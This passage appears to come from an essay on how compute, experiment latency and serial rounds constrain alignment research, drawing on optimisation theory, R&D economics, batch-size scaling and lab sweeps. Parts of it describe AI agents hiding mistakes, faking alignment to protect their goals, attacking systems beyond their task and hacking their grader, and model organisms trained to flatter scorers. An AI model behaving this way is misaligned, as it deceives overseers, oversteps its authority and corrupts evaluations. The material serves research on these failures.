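where vᵢ is the hidden direction of failure i, and γ is a small handicap that keeps later failures below earlier ones. Only the largest term matters at any point, so a query gives information about a single failure.

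In a space with very many dimensions, a point chosen without knowledge of a direction is almost exactly at right angles to it. If a researcher has found the first six directions, a million new guesses will all score close to zero on every remaining direction, so the handicap keeps the seventh failure above all later ones. The whole round can uncover only the seventh direction. The researcher therefore needs about N rounds to find N directions, and can't get close to the lowest point without finding them all.

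For this to work, γ has to be larger than the luckiest guess, and the handicaps add up, which limits Nemirovski's version to about d^(1/3) rounds. Bubeck and colleagues added a second function, called a wall, to hide the directions from most queries far from the centre. That allowed a smaller γ and extended the result to about √d rounds. With the constants in their theorem, 100 rounds of a million queries each still require a little over a billion dimensions. Large language models have that many weights, but their training minimises a function that isn't convex.

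Parallel queries start to help beyond √d rounds. For a function of 10,000 variables and an accuracy of 0.01, gradient descent takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. Bubeck and colleagues give a parallel method that takes about 460, again leaving out constants and logarithms, but it makes about 46 billion queries. It is about 22 times faster than gradient descent in rounds and uses nearly five million times as many queries.

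In some alignment work, the next experiment depends on the last result, particularly when failures hide one another. For example, a team might train a model to correct false statements and only then notice that it praises bad poetry. After fixing that, they might find that it gives in when users get angry. A thousand extra tests of the original model might not have exposed the later problems if its failure to correct false statements dominated every conversation.

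The comparison is limited because Nemirovski designed the function to be as difficult as possible, while real failures may share a cause, so that one repair fixes several. The construction also depends on seeing only the worst failure. If a query returned all N scores separately, d queries in a single round would be enough to work out every direction. An evaluation that reports twenty kinds of failure separately, instead of only the most severe one, might therefore save rounds, though it can't help with kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure.

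### Paying to avoid a round

None of these theorems counts delay as a loss, so they can't be used to decide how many experiments a laboratory should run at once. Economists studied that question during the Cold War. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, argues for parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of development. The case is clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

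*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through an example from Nelson's 1961 article in detail. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 it is a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and pick a good one if there is one.

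With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both are bad is 0.36, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The second prototype therefore lowers the expected cost by $2 million and saves seven months.

| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Total if a month's delay costs $1 million |
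|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Nelson concluded that building three prototypes at once was best if each month of delay cost $1 million. But Nelson compared only parallel plans. As Scherer points out, the Air Force could also build one prototype, test it, and start a second only if the first was bad. This plan is cheaper but slower than any of the parallel plans. Based on the figures in the table, it is the best of the four when a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

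An alignment team in this position would try several methods on small models before paying for one large training run. If the large run costs a hundred times as much as a trial, a few extra trials are easy to justify, even for a team in no hurry. The atomic bomb project took parallel development much further. According to Scherer, American officials initially supported five ways of producing the fissionable material, each with an expected cost of about $100 million, and their perceived ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

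*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) covers the case where many approaches might work and one success is enough. Ten independent approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of success, have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success. Trying all ten at once takes ten trials and one period. Trying them in turn, and stopping at the first success, takes an average of 4.5 trials and 4.5 periods. The parallel plan is therefore 4.5 times as fast and uses 2.2 times as many trials, a far better tradeoff than in the threshold search. The tradeoff is better because the researcher learns nothing about the other approaches from a failure, so running them all at once loses little feedback. Scherer notes that if earlier trials do improve later ones, the parallel plan gets none of that benefit and the case for waiting is stronger.

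Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out the best mix. They assume N candidate designs, exactly one of which is right, and a test that shows without error whether a candidate is the right one. Each test costs c, and each round of waiting costs c_τ. Their formula for the best number of batches is

n = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/c_τ)

rounded down. The last batch is always empty, so the real number of rounds is n − 1 (or one, if the formula gives n = 1).

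Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates, and each round of waiting counts as 100 tests. The search has up to four rounds, with 400, 300, 200 and 100 tests, and stops when it finds the right design. On average it takes 650 tests and two rounds, for a total of 850. Running all 1,000 tests at once is only modestly worse, with a total of 1,100, but running them one at a time is far worse, with an average total of about 50,000.

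The best plan depends on which cost changes. If tests become ten times cheaper, it is best to run all 1,000 in a single round. If waiting costs a tenth as much instead, because each test finishes sooner, the best plan has 13 rounds. Loch and colleagues call this second case "fast-sequential" and cite computer simulation in the car industry as an example of a technology that leads to it. Similarly, in alignment research, cheaper GPU-hours favour large rounds, while faster experiments and AI agents that read the results within minutes favour many small ones. A deadline makes delay matter more, which shifts the balance back towards large rounds.

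The effect of noise on the balance is less clear. In a 1999 version of their paper, Loch and colleagues prove that when tests are less reliable, it is best to run more of them in parallel, because each round settles less and the search would otherwise need too many rounds. In the abstract of the published version, they conclude the opposite, that noise makes parallel testing less attractive.

They are more confident about designs with separate parts. They use the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Trying whole combinations is impractical because there are 100 to the power 10 of them. But if each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 tries. Ten burglars could also work on one dial each, so separate feedback on each part makes the search both shorter and easier to divide.

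### Choosing better experiments

A laboratory can also save rounds by learning more from each one. A researcher who picks the right experiment on the third attempt instead of the seventh saves four rounds without extra GPUs.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose each experiment based on earlier results. Its eight tasks are open-ended machine-learning problems, such as curating training data or aligning a model against adversarial prompts. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, implements it and reports the result, and the Researcher then designs the next experiment. The Coder is the same for everyone, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the scores. Each attempt is given 40 hours of computing on one GPU and at most 120 hours of calendar time. Twenty-four human experts worked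 under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It could typically match the expert's 40 GPU-hours of work in about 17. Since the Researcher runs one experiment at a time, this saves time on the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish this from saving parallel compute, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster allows only more experiments per round. In the threshold search, getting a similar speed-up required running four experiments a day instead of one. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

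Some of this skill may come from better prediction, since a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out can skip it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and the results so far. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the score would be the same as last time) and the limit set by random variation. Better predictions would also reduce the compute needed for speculative running, because a team could leave out the unlikely branches.

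Extra thinking between experiments also seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments instead of sitting idle, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and the cost rose by 53 percent. The confidence interval for the efficiency factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the gain is real, extra thinking is a way to use compute to reduce the number of rounds without needing a list of branches.

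The tasks suit this kind of skill unusually well because scoring typically takes under ten minutes and the Researcher can see a score that closely tracks the final one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the human baseline still came from experts who could see the score. Alignment researchers often have no such score, or have one they don't trust.

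The models also found nothing fundamentally new. Among 540 of their final submissions, most adjusted or combined known methods, a few modified one, and none had a component missing from the existing literature. The same was true of the human submissions, so 40 GPU-hours may be too little to invent a new method. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

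TasteVal also starts from a problem that somebody else has chosen. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer to testing that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs where those preferences were strong. They estimate that researchers agree with one another 77 percent of the time on these pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

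## How short a single experiment can be made

Even a researcher who always picks the best next experiment has to wait out its latency, the calendar time from launch to a usable result. With plenty of machines, a project's duration is roughly the number of rounds of experiments times the latency of each round, so halving the latency saves as much time as halving the number of rounds.

Training is only part of an experiment's latency. A two-hour round of the sycophancy experiment might take ten minutes to load the model, 80 to train it, 20 to test it on the 500 questions and ten to grade the answers. The questions are independent, so with enough GPUs testing takes barely longer than the slowest answer, which cuts the round to about 100 minutes. The 80 minutes of training are much harder to shorten.

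### Why bigger batches stop helping

Training is a sequence of updates. In each update, the computer works out how a small change in every weight would alter the model's error on each example in a batch, averages the results, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Different GPUs can handle different examples within a batch, but update 501 has to start from the weights that update 500 produced. The main way to use more GPUs is therefore to make each batch bigger, in the hope that training will need fewer updates.

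Enlarging the batch works very well at first. A small batch gives only a rough estimate of the best direction for changing the weights, and doubling it gives nearly twice as much information, so about half as many updates are needed. Once the estimate is precise, further examples are mostly redundant. Even a perfect estimate is accurate only near the current weights, which limits how large each update can be.

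Two formulas, which date from 2018, describe the trade:

S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

S is the number of updates needed to reach a given error, E is the amount of data used in those updates, and B is the batch size. S_min is the minimum number of updates, approached with very large batches, and E_min is the minimum amount of data, approached with very small batches. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum data.

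Raising the batch size from B_crit to nine times B_crit cuts the number of updates from 2 × S_min to 1.11 × S_min and raises the amount of data from 2 × E_min to 10 × E_min. Training becomes 1.8 times faster but uses five times the data.

| Batch size | Updates (× S_min) | Data (× E_min) | Speed compared with B_crit | Data compared with B_crit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B_crit / 9 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
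| B_crit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × B_crit | 1.33 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 × B_crit | 1.11 | 10 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 99 × B_crit | 1.01 | 100 | 1.98 | 50 |

Below the critical batch size, B_crit, increasing the batch size speeds up training by a larger factor than it increases the data needed. Going from a ninth of B_crit to B_crit makes training five times faster and uses only 1.8 times the data. Beyond B_crit, larger batches can't double the speed again, no matter how many GPUs are used.

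The first formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. S_min updates remain however large the batch is, and the other E_min/B updates decrease in inverse proportion to the batch size. Amdahl assumed that the total work is fixed, but here adding GPUs increases it.

### Recent measurements

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) fitted these curves to language models trained at Cerebras. The curves fit well across model sizes, except at very small batch sizes, where models did somewhat worse than the formulas predict. The paper also found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of training text and doesn't depend on model size.

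The minimum number of updates therefore also grows as the square root of the data. A run on a hundred times as much text can use batches ten times as large, but it needs at least ten times as many updates. Large runs can use more GPUs than small ones, but they still can't finish as soon.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets its batch sizes with a rule that Zhang and colleagues measured. For a run on D tokens (words or pieces of words), the rule puts the threshold at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, and the paper stays 20 percent below that to be safe. At the threshold, a run on a billion tokens uses batches of about 390,000 tokens and takes about 2,600 updates, while a run on 152 billion tokens uses batches of about 4.1 million and takes about 37,000 updates. At one update a second, the smaller run takes about 43 minutes and the larger one about ten hours.

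Published thresholds can be hard to compare because people define them differently. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, so eight times as much work could run in parallel with almost no loss in performance. Zhang's rule puts the threshold for that run at about 1.2 million tokens, but Zhang and colleagues define the threshold as the batch size at which training needs 20 percent more data than the minimum, while Bergsma and colleagues use 100 percent. By the formula, the 20 percent threshold is a fifth of B_crit, so B_crit would be near 6 million tokens. That agrees with the 2026 result, though only roughly, because the training methods also differ.

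A laboratory can also shorten a run by training on the same data in larger batches, which takes fewer updates but produces a worse model. For a model with 610 million weights, Bergsma and colleagues measured a prediction error of 2.563 with 252 text sequences per batch. Batches four times as large cut the number of updates to a quarter and raised the error only to 2.592. Batches 32 times as large raised it to 2.891.

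Training a smaller model on more data may also shorten an experiment. When Bergsma and colleagues used large batches, models with 266 million weights and 80 tokens per weight took less time and compute to train than models with 610 million weights and 20 tokens per weight. A smaller model takes less time per update, and more data allows a larger batch.

### Chips that wait for chips, and tokens that wait for tokens

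After every batch, the GPUs must combine their results before any of them can start the next one, which limits how much adding GPUs can shorten an update. Suppose one GPU takes eight seconds to process a batch, and combining results takes 0.2 seconds however many GPUs are used. Eight GPUs then finish an update in 1.2 seconds, and 64 finish in about 0.33. A thousand take 0.21 seconds, and adding more can't bring the time below 0.2. Good software does some of this exchange while other computation is running, and faster links between chips shorten it.

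Engineers can also split the model itself across GPUs. Each layer of a language model works on the output of the one before, so the GPUs holding the last layer can't start on an example until the others have finished with it. Trammell calls this kind of dependence the serial depth of an experiment. More compute lets researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a single experiment.

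Reinforcement learning adds another wait. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A language model normally writes one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. If the longest answer in each batch is 30,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, every update has to wait five minutes, and a thousand updates take about three and a half days. Extra GPUs let the model write more answers at once but do little to finish the longest one sooner.

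One partial remedy is to start the update before the slowest answers arrive, though the model then learns from some answers that an older version of it generated. Another is to have a small, fast model predict the next few tokens and the large model check all the predictions at once. This is speculative running on a very small scale, and it works best on predictable text.

### Smaller experiments in place of large ones

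The best way to cut latency is usually a proxy experiment, a smaller and shorter experiment that predicts the result of a larger one. A model with a tenth as many weights, trained on a tenth as much text, needs about a hundredth of the compute. By the square-root rule, the minimum number of updates falls to about a third. Each update takes about a tenth of the time, since Bergsma and colleagues found that doubling a model's size doubled the time per update. The fastest possible run is therefore about 30 times shorter.

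Developers of the largest models have little choice but to run many small experiments, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger scales. Bergsma and colleagues write that training the largest models leaves no room for trying out settings, and *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the cost has severely limited research on the best batch size. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a rule for weight decay, a setting that controls how fast old updates fade, and it held for a run that used a thousand times the compute of one of their small ones. Capability laboratories test many changes to their training recipes in this way.

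Such curves give wrong predictions when two quantities rise together in the small experiments but not in the large one. Bergsma and colleagues varied compute and data separately and found that the best batch size depends only on the amount of data. Earlier researchers had concluded that it depends on total compute, which looks right as long as every model gets the same amount of text per weight, because compute and data then grow together. If a team doubled the size of its model and kept the data the same, a compute rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would raise the batch size by about 25 percent, when it should not change. The harm in this case is slight, and Bergsma and colleagues think DeepSeek's batch sizes were generally good, but extending a wrong rule a thousandfold could do more harm.

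Extending a curve also magnifies small errors in it. If the critical batch size grows as D^0.5 but a fit to small runs gives D^0.47, the prediction will be about a fifth too low after a thousandfold increase in data.

### When a small model gives the wrong answer about alignment

Unlike batch size, a behaviour such as deception may not mean the same thing in a small model as in a large one, because a model can't show the behaviour until it has the abilities the behaviour requires.

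In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Anthropic's August 2026 report on AI agents that develop alignment training methods, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used models with 2 to 7 billion weights, which one GPU could train in about 30 minutes. For each failure, they looked for a model that showed it. They rejected models that scored below 0.05 on a safety benchmark, because those models might lack the ability the benchmark requires, and models that scored above 0.9, because those had too little left to fix. As a result, no single small model could stand in for a large one on all ten failures, and different failures needed different models.

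The methods that the agents found on these small models also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that small models can serve as proxies over that range, but the range is short, and the best method from an earlier Anthropic project did not transfer to a production model. Successful transfer from 2 billion weights to 9 billion is weak evidence that a method will work on a model that can recognise a test.

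Quick tests can be misleading. To reject methods that made the model less capable, Chen and colleagues checked each one with 700 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The check takes minutes on one GPU, but it can miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed, even though the instruction-following score fell for every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five. More questions could have caught smaller drops, and more GPUs could have kept the check short. Testing on a single safety benchmark was also misleading, since agents that optimized for only one found methods that didn't generalize.

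A laboratory can protect itself by filtering methods with proxies and confirming the winners on the large model. It might screen 150 methods in half-hour runs, then test the best five side by side over two days. If each has a 50 percent chance of working on the large model, independently of the others, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. But the chances probably aren't independent. If the small model lacks the behaviour that matters, all five methods may fail for the same reason, and testing more of them won't help.

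### Behaviour that takes days to appear

Chen and colleagues ran half-hour experiments, which let an agent try many ideas. They warn that harder failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many runs of that length to see them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

More compute solves the part of this problem that comes from the behavior being rare. Suppose an agent hides its mistakes in 5 percent of three-day tasks. A team needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once. To tell reliably whether a fix has halved the rate, it needs roughly 900 runs with the fix and 900 without. With enough GPUs, all 1,800 can run at the same time and finish in three days.

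Running tests in parallel doesn't shorten the three days each one takes. If each fix reveals a new problem and the team needs ten fixes in a row, it will spend 30 days waiting for test runs, compared with five hours if the behaviour showed up in 30 minutes.

Sometimes the team can skip the early part of an experiment. If the trouble starts on the third day, the team can save the agent's files and conversation at the end of the second and launch a thousand continuations from there. Each test then takes one day. But the repaired model starts from two days of the unrepaired model's work. If the repair would have changed what the agent did on the first day, the shortened test can't show how the third would have gone. Simulating the environment can also save time, because an agent running a simulated business doesn't have to wait a week for a delivery.

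Capability research has the same problem when it trains models on tasks that last for days. Alignment would fall behind in the way Chen and colleagues fear only if capability keeps improving through shorter tasks with clear scores, while the failures that matter appear only in long ones. That seems plausible for now. A model can learn a lot of programming from problems that a computer checks in seconds, but there is no equally quick test for a habit of hiding mistakes over several days.

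### Models that nobody has built yet

An experiment takes longest when it needs a model that doesn't exist. Hubinger (2025) argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment research is in this position. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thinks current models are mostly well aligned but haven't yet presented the problems that gave people reason to expect alignment to be hard.

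One of these problems is supervising a system that is smarter than its supervisors. In November 2025, Hubinger said that people could still read what a model had done and judge whether it was acceptable. Those judgments gave researchers a correct answer to compare their methods with. When a model's work becomes too complex for people to follow, researchers lose that answer, and a method that relied on it may stop working.

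Hubinger is most worried about training models to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a company. Such training could reward a model for gathering money and influence, and turn it into an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals. Little training of this kind had been done when Hubinger wrote, so there was little to observe. The misaligned behaviour researchers had found was mostly easy to catch, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning.

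Greater capability might also change which kind of misbehaviour appears. A weak model is bad at acting like a superintelligent AI, so training discourages the attempt. A stronger model might succeed and be rewarded for it. Researchers who studied the weak model would then have studied the wrong character, however many experiments they ran.

Some past evidence had to wait for more capable models. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that pre-training alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model at 5 to 10 percent. By late 2025, Hubinger had lowered that estimate to 1 to 5 percent, partly because developers had built much larger models and the problem hadn't appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues more broadly that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls the models of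 2026 an almost endless gold mine by comparison. The essay also describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack its grader. A half-hour experiment on a single small model could hardly have shown this behavior.

Hubinger proposes building the missing model on purpose. A model organism, named after the mice and fruit flies used in biology, is a model that researchers train to have a particular flaw. Because they put the flaw there, they know what to look for and can tell whether a treatment has removed it. In one project Hubinger describes, researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents about an AI that flatters the system scoring it. They then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents, and the others appeared without further training. Hubinger thinks researchers can probably already use model organisms to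 study the effects of long-horizon training before those effects appear in ordinary models.

A model organism is still a proxy experiment and has the same weakness. Its flaw may differ from the one that arises naturally, so a treatment that removes the artificial flaw may not remove the natural one. Researchers can't measure the difference until they have the natural case, but they can do a lot of the work beforehand. They can build the tests, find out which treatments fail even on the easier, artificial flaw, and write down what they expect the next model to do. When that model arrives, they only need to check their predictions, which may take a few rounds of experiments instead of the dozens they would need if they started from nothing.

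Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*, agrees that alignment is still "on easy mode" but is more hopeful. Researchers only need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it; they don't have to align a superintelligence directly. People could still read and understand that model's work, and Leike expects to reach such a model through many small improvements. If so, each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, and evidence from the last one remains a fair guide. The argument is weaker if AI research speeds up so much that new models come faster than anyone can test them, a risk Leike also raises.

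Waiting for better evidence leaves less time to act on it. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) proposes that if safety-minded companies can't get a worldwide pause, they should pause together for as long as their lead over competitors allows. They would do this at the last possible moment, when they can do alignment research with AI just short of superintelligence. Alexander calls the plan dangerous. Hubinger's warning applies directly to it, since automated researchers may need a while to solve the hard problems, and a company in a race may not have that long. A late pause gives researchers the most relevant models but time for the fewest rounds of experiments, so it works best if only short experiments remain by then.

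### What fits into a waiting period

Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the suggested wait as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

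The wait is mainly meant to keep self-improvement from running out of control, but it also creates time for alignment experiments on the new model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that under Anthropic's version, safety and security researchers can use the model during the 14 days. They can study it and have it design and run their experiments, while capability researchers have to use the previous model.

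How much they can learn depends on latency:

| Length of one round | Rounds in 14 days | in 60 days | in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 672 | 2,880 | 4,320 |
| 2 hours | 168 | 720 | 1,080 |
| 3 days | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 weeks | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 weeks | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ninety days can fit at most 1,080 two-hour rounds or six two-week rounds, with no time between rounds. If a person launches only one round a day, the number of two-hour rounds falls to 90.

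Six rounds are enough to compare ten training recipes, or to complete the threshold search if each round has ten experiments. But if the new model's failures hide one another, six rounds may uncover only six of them. If the wait is 14 days, a team that finds a problem in a two-week test has no time left to test a repair.

Critics think both waits are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will lead to a model that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 90 days only about a year and a half. Those totals measure the time available for alignment research only if lessons carry over from one generation to the next. If each model brings new failures, researchers have a single wait in which to find them.

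Lifland's modelling suggests that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland welcomes the idea of a wait and wants a longer one.

Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, 2026). Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The delay still gives safety researchers time for three more two-week rounds before the run begins, but they will have to use existing models and model organisms because the new model won't have been trained yet.

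## What capability labs' sweeps and ablations show

Companies that train large AI models have run experiments in parallel for years, and a few have published the details. They ran the experiments to make models more capable, but the published studies are also a good record of which experiments can start together when GPUs are plentiful and which have to wait.

### A grid of 3,700 models

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 3,700 models from scratch to find a formula for the best learning rate and batch size for any language model. The training used nearly a million GPU-hours, which would have taken more than a century on one GPU.

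Their basic grid had eight learning rates and eight batch sizes, or 64 combinations. They varied the size of the model from 60 million to a billion weights, and the amount of text from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. From the best combination for each model size and amount of text, they fitted two formulas:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

The formulas use the number of weights, N, and the number of tokens, D. For a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, they give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and batches of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues had left that case out of the fit to use it as a test. They trained 120 models on it with different settings, and the settings from the formulas came within 0.09 percent of the lowest error. Those from four earlier formulas were 0.37 to 0.95 percent above it.

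No run in the grid depended on another's result, so with enough GPUs the whole grid takes only as long as its slowest run. Before running the grid, though, Li and colleagues compared two rules for how far to lower the learning rate during training. The usual rule made the best starting rate look lower than it was, so they used the other rule from then on. They could have avoided waiting for this comparison by running the grid under both rules, which would have doubled the compute.

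The error also formed a smooth bowl with a flat bottom as the two settings varied. A team with few GPUs could therefore find good settings for a single model with far fewer runs, spread over several rounds. The main benefit of the full grid is that later teams can use the formulas and skip the search.

It is less clear how far labs can rely on these formulas. Every run used the same learning-rate schedule, so the formulas predict only the peak learning rate, as *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which covers a larger language model, reports small-scale experiments in which the fitted rule depended strongly on which text was used to measure the error. Those experiments led to a learning rate of 0.00051, while another developer's formula gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for its different schedule.

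### Tuning one setting at a time

A grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, the rules that turn the measured slopes of the error into changes to the weights. AdamW is the usual choice, but the developers of several newer optimizers had reported training twice as fast. A fair comparison requires tuning each optimizer separately, and AdamW alone has eight settings to tune.

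Wen, Hall and colleagues worked in three phases:

1. They tuned one setting at a time, trying every value on a list while holding the others fixed. They kept a new value if it clearly lowered the error, moved on to the next setting, and repeated the process until nothing improved. They did this for each optimizer in six combinations of model size and amount of text.
2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with scale, and tuned only those in six further, mostly larger combinations.
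3. They fitted formulas to the twelve sets of results and used them to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion weights.

The searches for different optimizers could run at once, as could the trials of different values for one setting. But each setting had to wait for the one before, and each phase for the previous phase. If each of AdamW's eight settings had five possible values, one pass would take 40 runs in eight rounds. Trying every combination in a single round would take 390,625.

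Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, so some of the gains reported for new optimizers had come from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion weights.

### Four steps to a reinforcement learning recipe

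Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a reinforcement learning recipe that keeps improving as compute grows. They trained models on mathematics problems and described each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the average share of correct answers after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The researchers could estimate where a run would end up by fitting the curve to the first part of it.

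"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" first compared ways for some GPUs to keep generating answers while others updated the model. It kept the best method and tested six other design choices, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. It then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran ablations of it, each taking 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, it tested the recipe at larger scales, including in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

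The runs within each step could go side by side, but the steps had to follow one another. If every run used the same number of GPUs, the longest chain of dependent runs would take about 124,000 GPU-hours (4,000 + 4,000 + 16,000 + 100,000). Adding machines to run more in parallel would then make the programme at most three or four times faster than doing the runs one at a time, depending on whether the reported total includes the final run. The final run makes up most of that chain and could be shortened only by putting more GPUs on it.

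In the ablations, a component's value depended on what else was in the recipe, so the team couldn't test each one just once. Using more precise numbers in the last layer of an 8-billion-weight model raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when they added it to an early recipe. Removing it from the finished recipe made little difference to the same model, though the higher precision helped again on a larger one.

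More compute could have removed some of the waiting. Seven choices with two options each make 128 combinations, and testing them all at 16,000 GPU-hours each would have taken about two million GPU-hours. That would have replaced the first three steps with one, using roughly five times as much compute as the whole study.

### Successive halving

A full sweep uses most of its compute on settings that turn out to be bad. Successive halving saves much of this compute by starting a run for every setting, stopping the worst runs after a short time, and continuing the rest. Despite the name, a team may keep a third of the runs at each stage instead of half.

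Suppose there are 81 settings and a full training run takes 81 units of time on one GPU. The team trains every setting for one unit and continues with the best 27. It trains those until each has had three units in total, continues with the best nine, and so on.

| Settings still running | Total training per setting by the end of the stage | Compute used in the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
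| 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 1 | 81 | 54 |

The total is 297 units, compared with 6,561 for running all 81 settings to the end. But with 81 GPUs, both methods take 81 units of time, because the winning setting still needs a full run. Successive halving saves calendar time when GPUs are scarce, and with nine GPUs it takes 93 units of time, compared with 729 for the full sweep.

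A lab with plenty of GPUs can use the saved compute to try more settings. The 6,561 units would be enough to run 22 of these contests, covering 1,782 settings in the same 81 units of time. The wider search gets an answer sooner if it makes another round unnecessary.

The method relies on early scores to predict final ones. If the best setting has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of the four cuts, it has a 66 percent chance of reaching the end. At 70 percent per cut, the chance falls to 24 percent.

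Some good settings consistently start slowly, so repeating a contest judged on early results would eliminate them again. In the ScaleRL study, small batches looked better at first, but large ones overtook them. Letting the model write longer answers also slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers could flip late in training, as the learning rate fell. They recommend comparing models only at the end of training.

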